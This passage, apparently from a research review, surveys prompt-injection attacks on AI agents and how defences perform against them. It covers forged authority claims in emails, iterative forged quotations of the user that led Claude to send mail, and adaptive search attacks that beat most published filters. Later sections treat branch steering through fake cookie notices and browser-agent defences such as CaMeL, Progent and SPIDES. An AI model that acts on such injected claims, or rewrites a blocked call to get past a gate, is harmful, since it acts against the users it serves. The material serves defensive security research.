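The argument borrows from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes privacy norms as rules about how information flows, with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. A patient's test result may go to a specialist in confidence, but sending the same result to the patient's employer breaks the norm.

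Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this to an agent's actions as well as its disclosures. In one of their examples, a finance coordinator emails Alex to ask for a signed expense form and says that a standing procedure already clears Alex's assistant to send such confirmations. Alex has asked the assistant only to summarise pending emails. The coordinator, the recipient and the form may all be genuine, but the transmission principle is false because Alex never gave that clearance. If Alex had given it, sending the form would be right.

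Older attacks fit the same scheme. An attacker who plants a tag that imitates a system message forges the sender, and one who writes an order to ignore previous instructions claims authority they lack. The table gives a less obvious lie for each parameter, taken from ConVerse, a test in which a user's assistant negotiates travel or insurance with another company's agent.

| Parameter | What the other agent claims | Why it is a problem |
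|---|---|---|
| Sender | The diving operator's insurer requires this | The assistant cannot check that the insurer asked, or exists |
| Receiver | The deposit goes to "our payments partner" | The money goes to an undisclosed company |
| Subject | The user's spouse should co-sign the policy | The spouse has not agreed |
| Information type | This only holds today's price | It commits the user to a non-refundable deposit |
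| Transmission principle | This is standard protocol in Greece | The assistant has no way to confirm it |

An agent that gets all five right can still misjudge whether the user would want the action. It may also treat permission for one request as permission for another, or misunderstand how much the user has delegated.

### Emails that differ in one clause

The 4,200 pairs of emails were designed to defeat any filter that relies on telltale wording. Both emails in a pair mention the assistant, have nearly the same length and tone, and contain no command addressed to an AI. In the neutral version of the expense email, the coordinator invites Alex to have the assistant send the form, without claiming that anyone has approved it.

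Two Prompt Guard detectors could not tell the versions apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. This is a weak test of screening in general, because Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to catch explicit techniques, which the researchers had excluded. But no filter that sees only the email could reliably tell the versions apart, since the right response depends on what Alex asked for.

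Training made the results worse. When the user had asked only for reading, SecAlign-70B sent mail in 88.2% of the cases with a false claim of authority, compared with 54.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, the model without that training.

The untrained model's 49.8% rate on the neutral emails, which also invited a reply, suggests a tendency to reply more than deception. SecAlign's rate may be higher because it is better at producing usable tool calls, which the untrained Llama model often fails to do, and so also sends more mail it should not. Either way, the training gave no protection against this kind of lie.

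### Forging the user's own words

Static emails rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sent mail in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model revise the attacks. For each of 150 scenarios, this attacker ran three separate series of up to 15 emails, with feedback from a judge model after each email. At least one email succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, and the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

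In one scenario, Michelle asked for a summary of emails about staff training. The original attack said that a colleague in compliance had cleared her assistant to confirm attendance, and Claude flagged the claim as unverified. The attacker then added a forged quotation from an earlier reply by Michelle. Claude believed the quotation but only offered to send a confirmation. When the attacker made the quotation vaguer, Claude decided that a compliance record needed Michelle's personal approval. The third version of the quotation specifically mentioned training confirmations, and Claude sent the email.

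The best emails also worked on other models without further changes:

| Model | Original emails | Emails refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The test's system prompt gave the attacker an important advantage by telling the agent to send email directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which removed the simplest way to check a claim. The attacker also knew that prompt and learned from the judge how the agent had responded, information that a stranger sending emails usually would not have.

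In another set of attacks, the researchers told the attacker to use only persuasion, such as claiming that everyone else had confirmed or that the user would lose a speaking slot if the agent delayed. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, whose instructions allowed it to check with the user when unsure. The researchers treat that figure as illustrative because the attacker sometimes broke its rules and invented the user's consent.

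### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also misjudge context when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something else. The agent should have checked with the user. Showing it between one and ten earlier requests that did fall within the delegation made it more careful:

| Model | Acted on the out-of-scope request, no history | With history |
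|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not merely become reluctant to act. Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one case, the user lets the agent "make or update tasks" for Lena, and the researchers count raising a task's priority at her request as a mistake, though many users would call that an update. History can also mislead. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examines how an agent's stored memory can come to record approvals that nobody gave.

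In another 100 scenarios, one email thread contained two requests. For example, a paralegal asks a lawyer's AI assistant to update a case file, which the lawyer allows, and to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable, which the lawyer has not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of these cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Software outside the model could enforce the same rule by checking the recipient's address.

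### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. They first put the argument informally, for a fixed policy and an agent that cannot check claims against the facts. Their November revision adds a proof with these steps:

1. There is a situation in which an action is appropriate, and another in which it is not but an attacker has made it look appropriate.
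2. The agent receives the same information in both, including the results of any checks it can make.
3. The agent can respond only to the information it has, so it acts with the same probability, p, in both situations.

It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. The two errors always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of them must be 50% or more. Better training does not change this, and neither does acting at random.

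The third step is hard to dispute, and the first is easy to satisfy wherever strangers can write free text, so the argument depends on the second. The proof allows for verification, but applies only if the two situations still look identical afterwards. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. They expect pairs to persist because attackers can invent endless contexts, while each means of verification covers only some of them. That is plausible for a general assistant, but much less so for an agent that can only pay registered suppliers.

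Such pairs do occur. In a case from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a code repository, using the email address in a particular folder. If an attacker has changed the address, the agent gives the attacker access while doing exactly what the user asked. Requiring the user to type the address would prevent this, but then the agent could not help a user who did not know it.

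### What verification changes

An independent check can help the agent distinguish the two situations. The purchasing clerk cannot tell from the supplier's email whether the new bank account is genuine, especially if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. A call to the phone number already on file would probably settle it.

Software can do something similar for claims of approval. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that recognises an approval only if the harness recorded it when the user gave it. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In one test, a planted memory file contained the claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools approved in advance, the gate blocked the refund call, because nothing written in a file can create an approval.

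The gate had limits in other tests. In a mailbox-cleaning task, it blocked one call, but the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later request for permanent deletion reached a simulated tool. The gate also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because its separate check for copied data cannot always distinguish legitimate reuse from a leak.

An approval can also be genuine but not apply to the request it is used for. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) describes a document service that refused an agent's normal request for confidential files but released them once the agent supplied an approval token. The service had not checked whether the approval covered that requester, document, recipient and purpose.

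### Does "not perfect" mean "not low"?

The proof does not establish how often indistinguishable pairs occur, so it does not show that a good defence must have a high error rate. A developer can set p to zero for any action that depends on an unverified claim. Attacks that depend on such claims would then fail, but so would legitimate requests that depend on them. If 20 of every 1,000 legitimate requests depended on such claims, the agent would either fail at those 2% or ask the user 20 extra questions per 1,000 requests.

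An agent that acts on ambiguous situations is still vulnerable when those situations are rare, because an attacker can deliberately create the one context in which the agent complies, as the forged quotations did. The agent therefore has to keep attack success low by refusing or checking, and developers need to measure how much this interferes with legitimate work. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), studies almost always omit the rate at which a system blocks legitimate actions.

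At one extreme, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a single injected call is harmless if, from the moment the agent first reads untrusted text, software blocks every tool the injection could use. But an agent that serves one request after another needs to use those tools again, and the basic proof does not allow them to be unblocked.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful compromise. The tests use requests that require the agent to rely on outside text, such as paying the latest electricity bill. ARGUS labels each passage according to whether earlier trusted evidence supports it. Before a consequential action, it checks whether the supported passages justify every argument of the action and whether the action stays within the user's request. A note on the bill demanding a second payment "per compliance policy" would fail this check,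 because the agent has seen no such policy.

With GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the agent completed 35 of 40 ordinary tasks, down from 37 without the defence. When people who knew the whole design rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. So an imperfect defence can still keep attack success fairly low, even when the agent's action has to depend on context. But each rewritten attack got only one scored attempt, far fewer than the 45 emails allowed against Claude. The agent also finished the user's task in only 34.1% of attacked cases, slightly less often than with no defence.

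### What the other camps can reply

Developers can train models to resist false claims of authority, as they do with other attacks. Some newer models already handle such claims better. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave agents a software repair that required editing a protected test file, then added a forged message granting permission. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the file in 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol edited it in 2 of 7 runs with a full set of editing tools and in none of 11 with more limited tools. The samples are small and the message was fixed, so these results do not show how either model would handle an attacker who keeps revising the claim.

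Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a starting point, a method that trains models to reason about what is appropriate to share before they disclose anything. This should help when the context contains a clue, but it cannot help when a forged message is identical to a genuine one.

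Filters can also use context. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its detector the user's task and tells it not to flag instructions that the task requires. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the detector accepts instructions from that email. This avoids many false alarms, but the detector will also accept instructions from an attacker who controls Alice's account.

People who prefer external rules can accept most of the argument and still want software to make the final check. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, agree that policies often have to change during a task and that a model must judge some of those changes. They would show the model only a narrow, structured description of the proposed change, so that an attacker has little room to influence the model's decision.

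This is close to the other defence that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose, in which the model reasons about context and a separate system checks its claims against the facts. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes an earlier design, Conseca, that does part of this. Conseca writes a policy for each task using only the user's request and trusted context, and ordinary code then enforces the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hijacked agent could still combine steps that each look harmless.

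Xiang and colleagues would ask a person to decide cases that remain ambiguous, such as whether to install a package that a web page recommends. That helps only if the person knows something the agent does not, or takes the time to find out.

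## Do defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most attack success rates in the earlier sections come from static benchmarks, whose attacks researchers wrote before testing the defence. A low rate shows that the defence stops most of those attacks, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who learns how it works and keeps rewording the attack.

AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so any defence added to that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a program that searched for better wording beat the same undefended model in 75% of cases. In *AutoDojo*, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded after a language model had revised them just a few times.

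### What an adaptive test requires

Researchers have to decide what the attacker knows, how the attacker looks for better attacks, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success.

The adaptive attacker in *AttriGuard* learns which tool calls the defence blocked, but cannot see inside the model. Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, for example, reruns the agent on a neutral task. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON on Llama-3.3-70B in 76% of cases without this information. When the search was given details of the defence, it found planted text that stayed inactive during the rerun, and success rose to 95%.

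All the search methods in *The Attacker Moves Second* repeatedly propose attacks, score them, keep the best and revise them, which people can also do by hand. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes, reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on its scores, and evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts.

When an automated search finds no successful attack, the cause may be a poor search rather than a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, describes an automated attacker that scored zero throughout most of its runs and so had nothing to learn from, and it does not count those runs as evidence of robustness.

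*AttriGuard* allows the attacker 200 attempts per case. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800, although most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. They argue that a defence is not secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day.

Automatic scoring can mislead too. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked successful attacks by hand. Another limitation is that many adaptive attacks still use the scenarios of static benchmarks, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) points out. These attacks change their wording but not the attacker's goal or the user's task.

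### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

The table gives their results for evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The first eight rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last two compare Llama-3.3-70B with Meta SecAlign, the version of that model trained to resist injection.

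| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 attempts | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI classifier | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
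| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None (Llama-3.3-70B) | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Meta SecAlign and PIGuard made the attacker work about three times as long, though the medians leave out cases in which the search failed. The extra time would matter to someone typing attempts by hand but hardly at all to someone running an automated attack. PIGuard also stopped more attacks than the other filters, but with it the agent completed about half as many tasks.

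Two of the other defences against prompt injection also failed. A trained attacker beat StruQ in every case tested. It also beat Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker made the target model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which defences were in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because the program had one run per scenario, while there were often hundreds of participants. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

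These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. The search program, for instance, saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank defences. But the results show that a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attacks is poor evidence of security, and that a filter that stops careless attackers may not stop determined ones.

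Training may still produce a robust defence. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training. SecPO does this for language models. In its developers' own test, it resisted an adaptive attacker far better than Meta SecAlign did, though an independent attack would be a more convincing test.

### StruQ and SecAlign on more varied tasks

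The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one planted instruction, to print a fixed phrase. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a range of tasks, such as spam detection, summarising and multiple-choice questions. They also adapted the gradient attack GCG to the two defences. Both delete their reserved delimiters from outside text, so the attack used ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly to those delimiters.

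The scores below measure how well the model did the attacker's task, from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Attack | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks | Standard GCG | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Seven language tasks | Adapted GCG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Standard GCG | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Adapted GCG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

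The samples are small, with 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the questions, but much of SecAlign's apparent strength disappeared even without an adaptive attack, because the planted tasks were more varied. The defences also reduced utility more than expected from AlpacaEval. With no attack, the model's score on the seven language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

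GCG requires the model's weights, which an attacker has for an open model but usually not for a commercial one. Hand-written attacks scored at most 0.16 against StruQ and 0.14 against SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* also attacked both models through their internals, and Narisetty and colleagues put its success rates at up to 85–95% on unseen prompts.

Jia and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector called Attention Tracker. It had an AUROC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice test but missed 69% of contaminated texts at the threshold it used. An adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

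### LLMail-Inject's human attackers

In the public challenge *LLMail-Inject*, 839 people attacked a more realistic target by writing emails meant to make an assistant send a particular message. The organisers explained how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers and the tool's name. Participants could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which stages of the attack had worked.

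Fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase succeeded completely. That rate includes failed attempts by teams that later succeeded, so the organisers also counted the teams that eventually did. The team figures below are for GPT-4o-mini on the level that required stealing a number from another email. The attempt figures are averages over all levels and both models in the challenge.

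| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, a probe of the model's internal states | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | Not reported |

Participants had trouble writing an email that was both inconspicuous and effective. Emails that the defences caught triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that got past them. This helps explain why combining defences worked better than using any one alone.

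In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The organisers changed several things at once, so they cannot tell which change mattered most. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got through combined filters. Their attackers saw much more of the agent's behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

The organisers later replayed attacks from the challenge, unchanged, against other models. The attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign. On standard agent benchmarks, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. A larger and more varied set of human-written attacks can therefore expose weaknesses that a standard benchmark misses, even when no one searches for new attacks.

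### Are rules outside the model harder to beat?

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar systems, which fix the agent's plan before it reads anything. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a plan was bound to fail. They suggest testing these systems on tasks where outside text has to influence what the agent does next.

There is some evidence that rules enforced outside the model hold up better than defences that rely on the model. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences against an adaptive attack and found that some still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker model that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked them, while ordinary code that checked each reply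 before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the developer of such code knows which secrets must not get out, and it is harder to write a rule that recognises a payment to the wrong supplier.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B with an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, the language model that proposes policy changes after reading outside text. The attack presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step to get this model to add it to the policy. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs.

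| Workplace | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The small model ignored the office attacks even without a defence, so those results don't show whether Progent works. Without them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

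Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template by hand and did not search for a better one. They suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The test used only eight user tasks per workplace, and the researchers' company is building security tools on the same principle.

Progent's developers had already tried several attacks on the policy-writing model, using GPT-4o as the agent and automatically approving every request for wider permissions. Narisetty and colleagues report success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. An attacker might do better by using only permitted tools, for example to make the agent favour one product over another. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved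 tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

Recent work on CaMeL suggests that an attacker who knew the system might begin with tasks that require the agent to follow outside instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, though it completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded when the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL's model had written a program with a branch for every tool, so the file could determine which tools ran. Fixing the program in advance offers little protection if outside text can decide which branches run.

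*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes two further weaknesses in CaMeL, both found by Garby and colleagues. In the first, a program sets a default recipient and changes it only if an email meets some condition. If the email doesn't meet the condition, CaMeL may still label the recipient as trusted, even though the email determined which recipient was used. The second arises because CaMeL retries after errors. Whether a policy blocks a step can depend on private data, so repeated retries can reveal some of that data.

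These specific flaws do not show how often a determined attacker would succeed against CaMeL. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent adaptive test applied across CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

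The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average for one attempt is then 4.7%, and the formula gives 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, close to the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, including some in which no scenario is impossible. Whenever difficulty varies, applying the formula to the average overstates how many scenarios will eventually fail.

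Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, in coding environments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 instead describes the tests with one, ten and a hundred attempts as part of Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. That benchmark uses a fixed pool of attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models, so the figures do not measure an attacker who learns from each failure. They may also cover more than planted text, because the card charts indirect injections both alone and combined with direct injections and jailbreaks.

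The card reports Shade's coding results separately. The table compares them with newer figures from another benchmark, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
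| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, even though Shade's attackers adapt. Adaptation should raise the chance of success on later attempts, but here it did not offset the effect of some scenarios being harder than others. Where most scenarios are about equally vulnerable, adaptation could push the results above the prediction. A company therefore cannot work out its exposure to a persistent attacker from the one-attempt rate alone.

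### Who can keep trying?

How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment.

| Attacker's position | Attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Can run or subscribe to the same agent | Almost unlimited, in private | The agent's replies and actions, plus its internals if the model is open |
| Emails a company's private assistant | Several, but each may raise suspicion | Perhaps a reply, or stolen data arriving |
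| Controls a web page that agents visit | One or more per visit | Records of which pages the agent opened or which forms it filled in |
| Sends one job application to an unknown system | One | Usually none |

Attackers are most dangerous when they can practise in private. An attacker can fail hundreds of times on their own copy of a popular assistant, then send the victim only the attack that worked. Limits on the victim's mailbox don't prevent this. An agent with unusual tools and private instructions is harder to copy, but secrecy is a weak defence if those details leak.

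When attackers have to practise on the real system, detection helps even if it is unreliable. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker permanently blocked with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who keeps going succeeds before being blocked with probability

p / (p + d)

With p = 0.5% and d = 10%, the attacker has about a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being blocked, whereas without blocking the attacker would eventually succeed. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open another email account.

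An attacker with many targets can also succeed with only one attempt on each. If a planted instruction works on 0.2% of agents, a page that 10,000 agents read would compromise about 20 of them without the attacker needing any feedback.

### A test that could settle the question

To find out whether rules outside the model resist attacks better, an independent team would have to attack Progent, CaMeL and FIDES as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked filters and trained models. Narisetty and colleagues propose giving attackers the full policy and letting them use automated search, false claims about where data came from, side channels and attempts to deceive the person who approves actions. Skilled people should also attack the defences, since they sometimes find weaknesses that automated search misses.

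Many of the tasks should require the agent to act on what it reads, because fixing the plan in advance makes the others too easy to defend. The team should count both forbidden tool calls and harm done through permitted actions, such as paying the wrong registered supplier. It should report the share of scenarios broken after one, ten, a hundred and several hundred attempts, for both the defended agent and an undefended agent running the same model. It should also report how many ordinary tasks each agent completes and how often each asks for approval.

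If the share stayed near zero after several hundred attempts and the agents still completed most of their tasks, that would be strong evidence that the rules work. If it rose towards the levels in Nasr and colleagues' table, the low rates on AgentDojo would have been as misleading for these systems as they were for filters.

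## Can browser and computer-use agents be protected like agents that call tools?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent control calls such as `send_email`, which have a known effect and named arguments. A browser agent instead mostly clicks, types and scrolls. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page.

The web also gives attackers more opportunities, because anyone who runs a site, buys an advertisement or posts a review can write text that the agent reads. A page on a shopping site can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's private details, and often only the shop knows for certain which is which. The user is usually logged in to many sites in the same browser, so an instruction on one site can affect an account on another. Some input arrives as images, which a text filter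 cannot read. Any check that must finish before the agent's next action also adds delay, which accumulates when a task involves dozens of pages.

### One purchase, with tools and in a browser

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy earbuds called Aurora Buds if they cost less than £80 and recent reviewers find them comfortable. The product page, adapted from an example by Zverev and colleagues, shows a price of £79, the last digits of the user's saved card and the latest review, which contains an instruction to email an outside address.

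If the shop offered its own tools, CaMeL could write the whole program before any model read the review, but in a browser it would not have enough information to do so.

| What the agent has to do | With the shop's tools | In a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Find the price | Call `get_price("Aurora Buds")`, which returns a number | Look at a page that shows the price and the review together |
| Deal with interruptions | Read an error message in a known format | Notice a cookie banner, login page or sold-out notice, each of which needs a different click |
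| Buy the earbuds | Call `buy("Aurora Buds", 79)` | Call `click(640, 410)`, which does whatever the button at that spot does |

An ordinary browser agent therefore looks at the page after every click to choose the next one, and each look can expose it to the review. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, identify this need to look as the main difference from tool calling. An agent can learn what a tool does from the developer's description, but it has to see a web page to know what it can do there. Rules outside the model are also harder to apply. Software can check the item and price in a tool call against the user's request, but it cannot tell from the screen coordinates of a click whether the agent is buying the right thing.

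### Planning for screens the planner never sees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to plan in advance anyway. Their planner writes a complete program without seeing the screen, with a branch for each situation it can foresee. The program repeats three steps:

1. A quarantined model that can read images describes the current screen.
2. Another quarantined call compares the description with a situation the planner expected, such as a cookie banner, and answers true or false.
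3. The program follows the branch for that answer and clicks where the image-reading model located the button.

As in CaMeL, the review could not add a step to the program, such as sending an email. But the programs have to be long. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the new ones averaged 41.1 and 39.7 on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop and browser tasks. About half of the steps in the new programs were fallbacks that never ran.

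The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28.4%) in one attempt. A user could not safely let an agent try the same purchase five times. The loss was smaller for UI-TARS, a small open model, which solved 60 of 339 tasks alone and 51 in one attempt when a stronger model wrote the program.

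The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

An attacker who cannot add a step may still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker chose. A CaMeL policy might have blocked the action, but the researchers left policies out because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

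The researchers tried two other safeguards, with limited success. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code exposed the fake cookie notice in simple banners, where the code contained the label "Advertisement", but failed for more elaborate banners, where the attacker could replace that label. Asking other models to check the click did not work well either, because they had trouble catching fake cookie notices without also rejecting harmless pages.

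### Hiding what strangers wrote

Untrusted Content Masking, a method by Nikolić and colleagues, removes the parts of a page that the site's owner cannot vouch for before the agent sees the page. It uses the document object model (DOM), the tree of headings, paragraphs and buttons from which the browser draws the page, and replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder such as "user review". On a product page for earbuds, the agent can still see the price and the Buy button. To learn whether reviewers find the earbuds comfortable, the agent asks a quarantined model, which may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

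On ten websites built for the test, three commercial models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no planted instructions succeeded. Labelling all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took only 15 to 30 rules per site. If a site's owner provides no labels, a language model can infer them from the page's structure without seeing its text. But the guarantee holds only if every label is correct.

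Masking does not stop a reviewer from lying. A fake review can cause the quarantined model to answer "yes", and the agent will then buy the earbuds. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues developed with Microsoft researchers who had worked on FIDES, addresses this by tracking what influenced each action. The user lists the sites they trust, and those sites label each part of a page with whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted. It then applies these rules:

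- On a trusted site, the agent may click, navigate or submit a form only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action, because the user may be logged in there.
- On any other site, it may do these things if nothing untrusted has influenced the action, or if the site is allowed to see all the data involved. The same rule covers filling in a form without submitting it, on any site.
- SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that breaks these rules, and always blocks the agent from running its own code in the page.

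If the agent reads the quarantined model's answer about the reviews, it therefore has to ask the user before it clicks Buy.

The team tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the attacker could choose the output of any model that read the attacker's text, so the result did not depend on how well any model resists injection. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while between 4.6% and 6.8% succeeded against Untrusted Content Masking, depending on the model. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks.

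SPIDES also needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, which Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not. The test sites had correct labels, which real site owners would have to add and maintain. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to adding accessibility information for screen readers. SPIDES reads a text version of the page, so it does not help an agent that works from screenshots.

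### Keeping data from crossing between websites

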